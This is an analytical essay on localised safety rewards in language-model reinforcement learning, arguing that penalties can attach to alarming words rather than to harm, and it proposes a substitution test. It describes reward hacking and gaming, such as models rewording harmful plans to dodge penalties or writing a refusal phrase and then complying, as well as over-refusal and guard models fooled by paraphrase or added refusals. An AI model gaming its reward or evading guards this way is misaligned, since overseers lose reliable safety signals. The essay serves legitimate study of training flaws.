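# Surface-lexical credit in localised safety rewards: when training penalises words instead of harm

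## Localised safety rewards and what surface-lexical credit means

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reinforcement learning to make their answers safer. The model writes an answer, a second program scores it for harm, and training makes answers with bad scores less likely. Usually the score covers the whole answer. A localised safety reward is instead a penalty or bonus on particular words, phrases or sentences, meant to correct the specific parts of an answer that are harmful.

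Surface-lexical credit is reward or penalty that depends on the presence of a word rather than on the harm or help the text does. The part of an answer that looks bad can be different from the part that does harm. A slur or the name of a weapon is easy to notice, while a plan for hurting somebody may run over several sentences of ordinary prose. If the penalties fall on the noticeable words, training may lead the model to drop those words and keep the plan. Bonuses can fail in a similar way, because a model rewarded for writing "I cannot help with that" may learn to write the sentence and then help anyway.

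### How a reward trains a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until it produces an end marker. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The model is the policy, a rule that gives every action a probability in every state.

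The reward comes from a scorer, which can be a classifier, a second language model that acts as a judge, or a reward model (a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers). Perspective, a widely used classifier, rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) subtract that rating from 1 and use the result as a reward. A single reward for the whole response is called a sequence-level reward. Developers conventionally place it on the last token and give every other token a reward of zero.

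The training algorithm still has to turn rewards into a correction for each token, and it does so by way of two quantities. The return at token t is the sum of all rewards from that token to the end of the response, at token T:

G(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

(Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, set it to 1 when they trained a model to write more positive film reviews, and then it drops out.) The advantage is the return minus V(t), the return that the policy could expect on average from the same state:

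A(t) = G(t) − V(t)

The update makes a token more likely in that context if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the policy's reward from some point on averages 0.6 but is 0.2 this time, the advantage is −0.4 and the token at that point becomes less likely. Real algorithms also smooth and clip these values. A token's credit is the share of praise or blame it receives through its advantage.

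If tokens 91 to 110 of a 200-token response form a threat and the rest are harmless, a sequence-level reward of −1 still gives every token a return of −1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplest version of the update, which multiplies the gradient of the entire response's log-probability by a single number, the reward minus a baseline. That log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the same number multiplies every token's term. GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, also gives every token in a response the same advantage, as Zhang (2026) notes in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*. One score therefore contains very little information about which tokens earned it, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem.

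Training on many samples solves part of this problem. Greetings also open good responses, so over thousands of samples the rewards and penalties for them roughly cancel, while the penalties for threats add up. But this requires many samples, and responses have grown long. Zhang gives a range from about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems to more than 30,000 for hard ones.

A localised reward is an obvious remedy. Placing the −1 on token 110, where the threat ends, gives tokens 111 to 200 a return of zero, but tokens 1 to 110 still have a return of −1. Even in this simple case, a reward on one token also assigns credit to the tokens before it, although over many samples a good estimate of V(t) averages out most of the blame on harmless openings.

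Localised rewards seem to work, at least by the measure their users chose. Wu and colleagues had GPT-2, a small early model, continue web texts that tend to draw toxic language from it, and rewarded each sentence by how much it changed the Perspective rating. The most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity of 0.081, against 0.130 when the reward covered the whole text. Cao and colleagues, who had a stronger model mark the toxic spans (runs of consecutive tokens), also report faster learning. The gain vanished when they scattered the same proportion of span rewards over random tokens, so the placement of the reward matters. However, both groups measured toxicity with Perspective, which also supplied all or part of their reward. A lower rating could therefore mean either less harmful text or equally harmful text in words that Perspective rates as mild, and we cannot tell which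 from these figures.

### The substitution test

A simple check can. Take a response that draws a localised penalty and contains some conspicuous word. Replace the word by another of the same meaning, leave the rest alone, make sure that the response would do as much harm as before, and compute the penalty again. Whatever part of the penalty has disappeared belonged to the wording:

lexical share = (penalty before − penalty after) ÷ penalty before

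Suppose a user wants a former partner back and the response advises, "Stalk her after work until she agrees to talk." Suppose also that this sentence receives a penalty of 0.8, which drops to 0.1 when "stalk" is replaced with "shadow". The advice is the same and the woman is in the same danger, but the penalty has fallen by 0.7 out of 0.8, a lexical share of 87.5%. Only the remaining 12.5% penalises the advice itself. The figures are invented, and the measure is an illustration made for this text, not an established metric.

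The judgement that the harm has stayed the same must come from somewhere other than the scorer under test, or the check is circular. The penalty should be the total over the response, because a scorer that detects the advice may move its mark from "stalk" to "after work until she agrees", and measuring only at the replaced word would wrongly count that as a lost penalty. Averaging over several replacements would be better than using one, since any single synonym may be rarer or clumsier than the original and shift the score for that reason. As it stands, the formula measures the reward. To measure credit in the strict sense, one would replace the penalties with advantages, because an update can spread a penalty over tokens that the scorer never marked.

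The idea is closely related to one in the general theory of credit assignment. Zhang defines the credit of a unit of text, such as a token or a sentence, as the expected reward with that unit in place minus the expected reward with a reference unit substituted and everything else equal. He stresses that different reference units define different quantities. The substitution test amounts to choosing a synonym as the reference. A safety reward should produce a large difference when the reference is a harmless alternative, but a large difference when the reference is a synonym is a sign of a problem, because the substitution changes nothing that matters.

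Nobody seems to have published exactly this test on a localised safety reward, but in *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) ran a similar one on guard models, which are classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They had a language model paraphrase responses, kept the paraphrases that the same model judged to have the original meaning, and ran both versions through six open guards. Fewer than 1% of the responses that a guard had rated confidently safe had a paraphrase that changed the label. For responses rated confidently unsafe, the figure was between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard.

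That asymmetry is worrying because it means harmful text can pass the guard once it is reworded. But the evidence is limited. A single flip anywhere in a set of paraphrases counts, and percentages as round as 50, 60 and 75 suggest that few responses fell into the unsafe group. The paraphrases also recast whole sentences, so the result is more about phrasing in general than single words. Guards judge whole responses, so the result doesn't directly test localised rewards, but a scorer this inconsistent on full responses is unlikely to be more consistent when a developer uses it to mark spans.

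### Keeping the word and removing the harm

The converse test keeps the word but removes the harm, to see whether the penalty remains. Quotation can remove the harm ("he told police that he used to stalk her"), as can negation or a context where the word means something else ("a heron stalks fish in shallow water"). Together, the two tests fill a small table.

| Sentence | Alarming word | Harmful advice | Penalty that follows harm | Penalty that follows the word |
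|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalk her after work until she agrees to talk. | yes | yes | high | high |
| Shadow her after work until she agrees to talk. | no | yes | high | low |
| Do not stalk her; she has said no. | yes | no | low | high |
| Write her one letter and accept her answer. | no | no | low | low |

The two kinds of penalty differ only in the two middle rows. If a developer's test data consist mostly of sentences like those in the top and bottom rows, a scorer based only on vocabulary will look excellent.

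Both middle rows are necessary because a scorer can get one right and the other wrong. A scorer that is just a very long word list, with "stalk", "shadow", "tail" and "follow" on it, passes the substitution test because every synonym the tester tries is already on the list, but it still penalises the heron. Another scorer may handle negation and quotation well and still not respond to a harmful sentence that has no alarming word in it.

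Published examples of the converse test are easier to find than those of the substitution test. The best known is XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that contain alarming words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) cites "how to kill a Python process?" (a process is a running program) as a typical item, and reports that its own guard reached an F1 score of about 93 out of 100 on the benchmark. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of true cases found. So a classifier can learn not to flag a request just because it contains the word "kill", at least when the request is a short, plainly harmless question.

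*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) builds the test into a guard's training data. For every category of harmful example, its developers wrote a benign counterpart with a legitimate purpose, on the same topic and, where possible, with the same alarming vocabulary. They claim that this leaves the classifier only intent to go by. That is probably too strong, because the vocabulary doesn't always match and requests with legitimate purposes tend to have a tone of their own. But the design shows what a training set needs for its scorer to fill in the third row of the table correctly.

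### Some hard cases

Real text is less tidy than advice about stalking, and the definition has to give sensible answers there as well.

When a response insults the user with a racial slur, the word itself is much of the harm, so it is right to assign credit to that word. A substitution test is valid here only if the replacement keeps the harm fixed. Replacing the slur with "person" makes the sentence milder, so even a good penalty should fall, and the fall proves nothing. The valid replacement is another slur for the same group. If the penalty remains after that change, it tracks the insult rather than the specific word. Some of the harm may also lie outside the slur. "Go back where you came from" is an attack with or without one, so a penalty that drops to zero when the slur is removed doesn't cover that part of the harm.

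The same slur can appear in quotation marks in a newspaper report of an assault. Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and a reporter who quotes a slur mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on counterspeech, replies that contest hateful posts and often repeat part of their wording. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the counterspeech as hateful (give or take about 7.5 points) and missed about 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 did better, at about 9% and 20%. Both made both kinds of error, as one would expect from a scorer that relies on vocabulary, though the error rates alone do not prove that either does.

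Cao and colleagues give a localised example of surface-lexical credit, apparently without noticing it. They instruct their span-marking model to mark the shortest toxic span possible, and they include some worked examples. In one, a taxi driver pulls away yelling that he is going to kill someone, and the spans marked as toxic are "yelling" and "kill you!". The sentence only reports a threat. A developer might still reasonably prefer a model that does not narrate threats unasked, and the instructions' definition of toxic language covers threats, but a penalty on "yelling" is hard to defend on any definition.

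*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) tested whether quotations and slurs distorted the average toxicity of counterspeech by removing quoted passages, replacing common slurs with "person", and recomputing the average. It hardly changed. Only a few slurs were among the thousand most characteristic words of that counterspeech, and the paper concludes that mentions were probably too rare to distort the average. A reward that mishandles quotation may therefore do little damage in ordinary conversation but a good deal in training on news, court documents or forum moderation.

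A weapon's name in a history lesson is harder to judge than a quoted slur, because the name does carry information. Text that names a nerve agent is more often dangerous than text that names a vegetable, so a scorer can properly give the name some weight. The scorer goes wrong when nothing else in the lesson can cancel that weight. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model of the same name, describes errors of this sort. When its developers manually reviewed misclassified examples, they found harmless prompts that had apparently been flagged for "charge", "punish" or "burn it down", and others in which the guard had confused mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm. They add that many of the apparent errors were doubtful labels in the benchmarks, so the error rate is lower than it looks. Conversely, when a response explains how to make a weapon, the harm lies in the procedure,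 and the response would be just as useful to an attacker if it said "the compound" throughout.

The next example is a plan to harass a colleague in polite words. The plan is to correct her in front of clients, leave her off invitations, and copy her manager into every small query until she asks for a transfer. The substitution test can't start by replacing a word here, but it can be run in reverse by adding a crude name for the colleague and measuring how far the penalty rises. If it rises from almost nothing to 0.8, the reward is penalising the name, not the plan. This case also shows a limit of localisation. Each step on its own happens in offices every day, and the harm lies in their combination and purpose. The right span is therefore the whole plan, or at least the sentence that gives the purpose, and asking a scorer for the shortest harmful span rules that answer out.

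In the last case, a response opens with a stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot help with that", then supplies what it has just refused, and still receives a bonus. The test is to delete the phrase, keep the content, and measure how much of the bonus disappears. If all of it does, the bonus was for the phrase. As with the slur, crediting the words is sometimes correct. If the whole response is "I won't help with that", that sentence is the refusal. Telling the two cases apart requires reading the rest of the response.

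Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, ran almost this test on guard models. They added a sentence of refusal to otherwise unchanged harmful responses and counted how often the verdict changed from harmful to unharmful. For some guards it changed in a considerable share of cases, but for others it changed hardly more often than when the added sentence was irrelevant. The most affected guards were trained on data in which refusals were almost never labelled harmful. Complete refusals also had more effect than fragments of them, so these guards are not just reacting to single keywords. They detect that the text expresses a refusal, then give that too much weight relative to the content. Pinneri and Louizos found that the exact wording of a refusal matters too. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations"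 a score of 0.41. The two differ somewhat in meaning, since only the second mentions anything unsafe, but it is hard to see why a refusal should count as unsafe at all.

### Two things it is easy to mistake for it

Much of the evidence above comes from scorers that rate whole texts. A fair objection is that a scorer reacting to keywords will also distort a sequence-level reward, so the problem may not be specific to localised rewards.

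The bias also appears without localisation. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, which ranged from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Slurs and words for violent crime ranked at the bottom, which is reasonable for that question, but so did harmless terms for groups of people. One small model ranked "pathologist" next to "killers", below many word fragments and bits of computer code that make no sense as an answer. A one-word response is an extreme case, since no context can outweigh the word. Longer texts cause a related problem. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that reward models of all types and sizes lost accuracy, often substantially, when familiar test items were paraphrased or otherwise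 transformed.

A whole-response reward can also teach the policy to fixate on words. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a reasoning model through safety training with such a reward. Between steps 40 and 100, the reward was already close to its maximum, but the model refused more and more harmless requests. They interpret this as a sign that alarming words in the request had begun to trigger refusals. This is plausible, but the curves alone show only that refusals rose. The failure is related to surface-lexical credit but distinct from it, because the alarming words were in the user's prompt and no reward had marked any of them.

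A biased scorer gets the amount of the penalty wrong, but localisation can put the penalty in the wrong place even when the amount is right. In the design of Cao and colleagues, the total reward is a weighted sum of a score for the whole text and rewards for marked spans. Suppose that the whole-text score is sound and stays bad when "shadow" replaces "stalk", while the span marker, instructed to find the shortest toxic span, marks "stalk" in the original and nothing in the new version. The localised part of the reward then depends entirely on the word. Running the substitution test on both the whole-response score and the local penalties distinguishes the two failures. If the substitution makes both more lenient, the scorer is biased towards keywords and would do damage under any reward. If only the local penalties become more lenient, the fault lies in the localisation.

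Correct credit assignment can also resemble surface-lexical credit, because the harm sometimes sits in one or two tokens. If a response tells a parent to give a child 20 millilitres of a medicine when 2 would be safe, the number is the harmful part and the penalty belongs there. Both tests can be applied to this example. If "20" is changed to "twenty", the danger remains and so should the penalty. If "20" appears instead in a sentence warning against that dose, the penalty should go. A short or conspicuous span is therefore not evidence either way until someone has changed the wording and the harm separately.

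### The claim in four premises

The full claim is that localised safety rewards teach a model to reword and hedge instead of making it safe. It combines four claims, one about rewards, one about the arithmetic of training, and two about what models end up doing. The full claim fails if any of the four is false, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all of them.

1. Credit lands on words. When developers attach safety penalties to parts of a response, the penalties, and the blame that the update derives from them, come to rest on conspicuous vocabulary more than on the harmful content. The substitution test and its converse bear on this premise directly. It could be true of some ways to localise a reward and false of others.

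2. The update suppresses words more than plans. Even if a penalty sits on one word, training might still make the whole harmful response less likely, since blame also reaches the tokens before the word and all tokens share the parameters of one network. The premise is that the penalised word loses much more probability than the plan around it.

3. Rewording is the easier escape. A model under a lexical penalty can avoid it by giving up the harmful content or by finding other words. The premise is that training finds the other words first, because they need a smaller change to what the model already does. This depends on the scorer as well as the model: if the scorer penalises the synonyms too, rewording may be no escape.

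4. Bonuses on safe-sounding phrases buy the phrases. Where the reward is for a refusal formula, a warning or a caveat, the model produces more of these without a matching change in what it delivers. The result can be hollow hedging, in which the caveats stand around an unchanged answer, or over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests because declining pays. This premise does not depend on the other three, and it could hold in a system whose penalties were all in the right place.

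## How localised rewards come to rest on conspicuous words

Whether a local penalty lands on a word or on the harm depends on how the developer computes it. Researchers have tried at least five ways, and the first premise fits some of them much better than others. Some designs pull the penalty towards single words almost by construction. Others can penalise harmful sentences that contain no alarming vocabulary, and one rewards the word "bombs". None of the experiments measured how much of its reward depended on particular words, so the case rests on the reward formulas, the published prompts and examples, and a few comparisons between trained models.

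Several of those models were versions of GPT-2, writing a few dozen tokens at a time. These experiments are outdated as measurements of safety. Their reward formulas matter more, because later work has applied much the same ones to larger models.

### Rewarding the change in a score

The simplest local reward needs only a classifier that can rate any piece of text. Wu and colleagues reward each sentence by the fall in the Perspective rating:

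reward(j) = rating(sentences 1 to j−1) − rating(sentences 1 to j)

If the second sentence raises the rating from 0.1 to 0.6, it receives −0.5. If the third sentence then lowers the rating to 0.4, it receives +0.2. When we add up the rewards, each intermediate rating is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the rating of the empty text minus the rating of the full response. Local rewards that add up to one overall score in this way are called telescoping rewards.

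For the substitution test, this means that a telescoping penalty summed over the whole response is as lexical as the classifier behind it, apart from the fixed rating of the empty text. Localisation adds no bias to this total, but it determines where in the response the penalty falls. The table below applies invented ratings, from a classifier that reacts strongly to "stalk", to the earlier advice about a former partner.

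| Words added | Rating so far with "stalk" | Penalty | Rating so far with "shadow" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalk / Shadow | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| her | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| after work | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| until she agrees to talk | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 0.80 | | 0.10 |

In the first version, half of the penalty falls on the first word and only one eighth falls on "until she agrees to talk", the words that turn the advice into coercion.

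The rating's upper limit of 1 causes a further problem. If a response opens with a slur that raises the rating to 0.95, the rest of the response can add at most 0.05, so even a dangerous plan gets almost no penalty of its own.

Much of this is hard to observe when each sentence gets a single reward. Wu and colleagues place the reward on the sentence's last token, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm) passes it back to earlier tokens, so the reward itself doesn't single out any word. Their responses were also at most 48 tokens long, or two to three sentences, so we can learn little from the experiment about what happens to a plan that runs over a page. The results do rule out one easy way of lowering the rating, writing garbled text. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, stayed at 9.77, close to the untrained model's 9.58,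 while the whole-response reward raised it to 11.75. But perplexity would be just as low if the model had learned to reword fluently.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, go down to the single token with a method called TOLE. They start from Bayes' rule. Let c be a property that the finished text should have, such as being non-toxic. Then

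P(token | text so far, c) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(c | text with the token) ÷ P(c | text so far)

A model that wrote only texts with property c would multiply each token's ordinary probability by the factor by which that token changes the probability of c. A token should get credit for the change it causes, not for a high score that earlier tokens had already secured. TOLE measures this change as the difference between the probabilities of c before and after the token, instead of their ratio.

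This is the best argument for score differences, and it gives no reason for the penalty to fall on slurs or weapon names in particular. If the classifier's rating of an unfinished text were the true chance that the finished text will do harm, the penalty would fall where harm became likely. In the polite plan to drive out a colleague, that would probably be the sentence that gives the purpose. So the premise is true of score differences only to the extent that the classifier's rating jumps at particular words.

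Real classifiers are particularly weak here because people usually train them on complete comments. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TOLE's classifier should in theory learn from unfinished texts as well, but report that an ordinary classifier did about equally well in their experiments. That was presumably good enough for the benchmark, but it doesn't show that an ordinary classifier is reliable on single words. "How do I kill" looks much worse than "How do I kill a Python process", so a classifier that would pass the full question may still raise its harm rating at "kill" and lower it again only at "process".

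Under a telescoping reward, the later fall cancels the earlier rise if the algorithm adds up later rewards when it computes each token's credit, as PPO does. TOLE instead multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own reward alone, so "process" gets the offsetting reward and "kill" keeps its penalty. TOLE also passes every difference through a sigmoid, which maps an unchanged score to 0.5 and a falling score to less than 0.5, so its rewards no longer telescope. Of all the designs considered here, TOLE assigns credit most narrowly, because it gives credit only to the token at which the score moved and not to the sentence that led up to it.

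The developers saw part of the danger. They warn that a model trained on the raw rewards may come to flatter the classifier's scoring pattern, which would make its text less varied. Their remedy has two steps:

1. Sort the collected rewards into intervals by size, with the boundaries at quantiles, so that each interval holds an equal share of them.
2. Add random noise to each reward, but keep it inside its own interval.

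The noise makes it pointless to optimise for small differences in reward, such as the one between two pleasant adjectives that the classifier rates almost equally. But the procedure deliberately keeps the order of the intervals, so it does not correct the classifier's consistent mistakes. If "kill" reliably receives one of the worst rewards, it will still receive one of the worst after the noise is added, and if "shadow" reliably avoids a penalty, it will still avoid one.

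On GPT-2, TOLE lowered toxicity further than PPO with a whole-response reward. The most toxic of 25 continuations averaged 0.206 for TOLE and 0.288 for PPO, or 0.223 and 0.291 on story prompts unlike those in training. Perspective rated the continuations, while the training reward came from a separate classifier that the researchers had trained on about 1.5 million labelled comments. Using separate tools is better than using one for both jobs, because a policy that had learned only its own classifier's quirks should have done worse on Perspective. But both tools were trained on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, so if training on such data makes a classifier rate by vocabulary, both probably do.

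### Spreading a reward model's score over the tokens

Reward models learn from people's preferences between whole responses, so they might capture more than a toxicity classifier does. *RED* (2024), by Li, Li and colleagues, a different group from the one behind TOLE, turns such a model into a source of token rewards without retraining it. A reward model computes an internal vector for every token, and a small final layer converts the last vector into the score. RED applies that layer to every vector and rewards each token by the change in score since the previous one, so the rewards telescope, as before. In the paper's example, the question is whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the word "Yes" at the start of the answer receives the largest reward.

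That is a fair example of credit on a single word, because "Yes" settles the question. But training shapes the reward model's score only at the end of complete responses, so the scores along the way are untrained by-products. Christian and colleagues' ranking of one-word answers, which has harmless names for groups of people near the bottom, gives some evidence of what these scores look like at the first token. The ranking is in effect a list of the rewards that a scheme like RED would give to opening tokens on that prompt. Later tokens are scored with more context, so the distortion there may well be smaller.

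For the safety experiment, Li and colleagues trained two models on SafeRLHF, a dataset with a million human labels. One scored helpfulness, and the other, called the cost model, scored harm, with a lower cost meaning less harm. They redistributed both scores over the tokens and combined them, either in a fixed mixture or with a weight on harm that adjusts automatically during training. They then trained the language model with both PPO and RLOO, a simpler algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of other responses to the same prompt.

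| Base model and training | Cost without RED | Cost with RED | Rated safe without RED | Rated safe with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, PPO, fixed mixture | 0.674 | 0.406 | 50.3% | 54.9% |
| LLaMA, PPO, adjusting weight | −0.184 | −0.280 | 67.2% | 67.3% |
| LLaMA, RLOO, fixed mixture | 0.852 | 2.049 | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| LLaMA 3, PPO, fixed mixture | −0.445 | −0.766 | 58.2% | 65.3% |
| LLaMA 3, PPO, adjusting weight | 0.033 | −0.102 | 51.6% | 57.3% |

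According to the cost model, the token rewards made the model somewhat safer in four of the five comparisons. In the RLOO run they made it clearly less safe, while its helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27. The researchers attribute this to RLOO's failure to keep the two objectives separate. Whatever the cause, local rewards made the optimiser better at pursuing a mixed objective that allowed the model to become more helpful by becoming more harmful.

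When asked to pick the better response from the same RLOO models, GPT-4 preferred the RED version in 20% of cases and the other in 12%, with the rest tied. GPT-4's preferences suggested a slight improvement, whereas the cost model's scores showed a sharp rise in harm. Helpfulness may have influenced GPT-4's choices, or the cost model may have reacted to wording that GPT-4 treated as harmless. The published averages can't show which explanation is right, but a substitution test on the cost model could.

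In one of the paper's sample conversations, the user urges somebody to pick up dropped money before its owner notices. The reply from the model trained without RED is to grab it quietly, tuck it away and leave. The reply from the model trained with RED suggests returning the money or giving it to charity, which is a real change. But it also says that it doesn't matter whether the man realises, advises picking the money up before someone else does, and twice recommends that the user "prioritize the ethical considerations". Ethical language alongside advice to take the money may be a pattern to look for, but a single sample can't prove where the credit went, and the paper prints no token rewards for this one.

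Li and colleagues had twenty annotators judge the token rewards directly. Each looked at ten responses, with a reward shown for every token, and together they judged 97% of the reward sequences reasonable. This is weaker evidence against the premise than the figure suggests, because the questionnaire instructed annotators to focus "solely on the most important words". A scorer that reacts to a slur and ignores the plan around it would pass, because the slur probably is the most important-looking word. To catch surface-lexical credit, annotators would have to judge whether the rewards were still reasonable after somebody had changed the wording and kept the meaning.

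Their sensitivity test helps show how much misplaced reward matters. They added random noise to each token's reward and corrected the last token so that the total stayed the same. Even when the noise was as large as the natural variation in the rewards, the trained model beat one trained with a single reward for the whole response on a question-answering task. They conclude that the redistribution needn't be optimal. I accept that for random errors, which average out over many samples, but a bias towards conspicuous words has the same direction every time, so more samples reinforce it.

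### Asking a critic to mark the span

A language model that reads the whole response could, in principle, mark a threat even where no classifier's rating would jump. In Cao and colleagues' method, RELC, the critic is either GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 criticising its own writing. What the critic marks depends largely on its instructions, which in this case have opposing effects.

The prompt's definition of toxic language covers threats, prejudice, personal attacks and subtle forms of bias, which favours marking content, but the request for the shortest possible span favours marking individual words. The three worked examples are just as divided. In the first, the speaker doesn't know why women "even bother with" physics, since they're "just not cut out for it", and the two quoted phrases are the toxic spans. The sentence contains no slur, and none of the marked words would appear on a list of toxic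 vocabulary. The spans also leave out "women", so the penalty doesn't fall on the name of the group. This example is a clear counterexample to the premise that localised rewards come to rest on conspicuous words, at least as an instruction to the critic.

The second example is a harmless remark about reward shaping, with nothing to mark. The third is the taxi driver's reported threat. Together, the examples show the critic both harmful and harmless text without alarming words, but they don't include an alarming word that the critic should leave unmarked. The closest is "yelling" in the third example, which is among the spans labelled toxic.

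Marking even a short span can also change the reward more than one might expect. In the paper's illustration from film reviews, every token in a negative span receives −1, which training then multiplies by a weight. For detoxification, the text gives this weight as 0.5 and the table of settings as 0.2. If the same −1 applies there, marking the three tokens of "kill you!" lowers the reward by 1.5 or 0.6, while the rating of the whole text can change it by at most 1. A few marked tokens can therefore outweigh everything else in the response. Marking a plan of 60 tokens would lower the reward by 30 or 12, an absurd amount next to the penalty for a slur. Asking for short spans keeps penalties within bounds under this design, but dividing a fixed penalty among the span's tokens would also do so, without discouraging the critic from marking the plan.

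RELC beat PPO by a wide margin on its own benchmark. The most toxic of 25 continuations averaged 0.133, against 0.218 for PPO, and the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 4.4% to 0.7%. When Llama 2 acted as its own critic, the corresponding averages were 0.176 and 0.276. But the continuations in the GPT-2 test were at most 20 tokens, or about 15 words, which is enough for an insult or a threat but too short for a plan. These figures therefore couldn't have shown whether RELC penalises plans, even if a better judge than Perspective had rated the continuations.

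A run without the Perspective reward is more informative. Cao and colleagues report that training on the critic's marks alone also scored better on Perspective than training on Perspective's reward alone. The detoxification prompt doesn't show the critic any Perspective rating, so its marks were independent, and they evidently agree with Perspective's ratings to a large extent. They could agree because both track harm, or because both respond to the same words. In texts this short, the harm usually lies in those words anyway, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

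The ablation with randomly placed rewards has the same limit. It shows that the critic's choice of tokens carries information, but a fixed list of swear words would also beat random placement. A sharper test would compare the critic with such a list. If the list did as well, the critic would add nothing beyond vocabulary. If the critic did better, one could check whether the gain came from marked spans that contained no listed word.

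People who mark spans face the same problem of where to stop. When Wu and colleagues had two crowd workers mark errors in each of 300 answers to factual questions, the workers seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim. The researchers therefore expanded the marks to whole sentences or, for irrelevant text, to the parts between commas and semicolons. These were factual errors, so the finding applies to safety only by analogy, but I suspect the problem is worse there. The boundaries of a slur are much clearer than those of a manipulative passage, so any scheme that relies on exact agreement between annotators will tend to favour marking slurs.

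### Blanking out words

Removing a word and measuring how far the score moves is another way to find out what the score depends on. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) do this in *Robust Critics*, with a system that chooses a chatbot's replies to users who may be attackers. A reply earns one point if a language model judges that it helped a well-meaning user and another if a guard model classifies it as safe. The score also includes a measure of how closely the reply matches the system's guess at the user's intent. A token's contribution is the score of the full reply minus the score with that token masked. Under Zhang's definition of credit, the reference here is a blank, whereas in the substitution test it is a synonym.

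They point out that masking one token at a time can mislead. For example, in "Do not transfer to accounts that are not verified", masking either "not" makes the instruction subversive, but masking both makes it harmless again. They therefore mask each token alone and together with one other, and average the results. Suppose that a safe instruction scores 1, a subversive one scores 0, and the two "nots" are the only candidates for masking. Masking one "not" lowers the score by 1, and masking both leaves it unchanged, so each "not" gets an average credit of 0.5 instead of the 1 it would get from being masked alone.

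The correction weakens quickly as the number of candidates grows. With k candidate tokens, there are k ways to mask a given "not": alone, or with one of the k−1 others. Only one of these also masks its partner. If the other tokens make no difference, the average is (k−1)/k, which is 0.9 for ten candidates. The pair therefore has only a small effect on the average. Masking larger groups would help, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that the researchers stop at two.

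Masking has a more basic problem with harm that runs over several sentences. Masking "clients" in the plan against the colleague, or "clients" and "invitations" together, leaves the plan intact. Every step is replaceable, so every token receives a contribution near zero, although the reply as a whole may score badly. By contrast, masking a slur in an otherwise mild sentence removes the harm. Masking therefore assigns more credit to words when harm is concentrated in them, even with a flawless scorer. The guard increases this bias because its contribution to the score is either 0 or 1, so a word earns credit from it only if masking that word flips the verdict.

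Belaire and colleagues also filter the tokens before masking starts, keeping only the k tokens with the highest attention in the model's last layer. Attention weights set how much each token draws on the others, and it is an open question whether the tokens with the highest attention are the ones that carry the harm. The RED paper tested an older method that divides a reward among tokens entirely by attention. A question-answering model trained this way scored −0.43, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PPO and 3.48 for RED. The paper suggests that attention may not capture what the reward model's score depends on. Using attention to shortlist tokens is less risky than using it to assign the credit, but a harmful token that misses the shortlist gets no credit.

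Unlike the other work, *Robust Critics* uses the credit to choose between replies, not to retrain the model that writes them. Belaire and colleagues train a critic to predict token credit and have the frozen model write five candidate replies. They average the critic's predictions over each reply, then pick one at random, with better odds for higher averages. Lexical credit therefore can't teach the model to reword. At worst, it would favour a reworded harmful reply that happened to be among the five.

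In conversations about medicine, credit by masking worked better than the simpler rules of giving every token equal credit or giving later tokens more. With the whole system, GPT-5.4-mini withstood 75.5% of simulated attacks in these conversations, up from 45.9%, and still completed 96% of harmless requests. But most of the system is for guessing the user's intent, so the gain isn't evidence for token credit in particular. The simulator also judged each reply by the same definition of reward that the researchers used in training. When they trained with three different guard models as the harm detector, the defence rate on the medical conversations stayed between 58% and 65%, which makes it less likely that the results depend entirely on one guard's vocabulary.

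### Comparing the response with a preferred one

The remaining method uses no harm score. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues train a model on pairs of responses, one preferred by people and one rejected. The model learns to rewrite the rejected response as the preferred one and to copy the preferred one unchanged. During reinforcement learning, this rewriter receives the policy's response. Each token earns +1 as long as the response matches what the rewriter would have written. After the first mismatch, a token that differs from the rewriter's choice earns −1 and a token that matches earns 0.

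In the paper's example, the user asks how to make bombs and the response begins "Making bombs is unsafe." Every token in that sentence, including "bombs", earns a point because the rewriter would have written the same. The first penalty falls on the next word, "If", where the rewriter would have written "You". This localised safety reward therefore credits an alarming word in a harmless sentence, as the converse of the substitution test requires.

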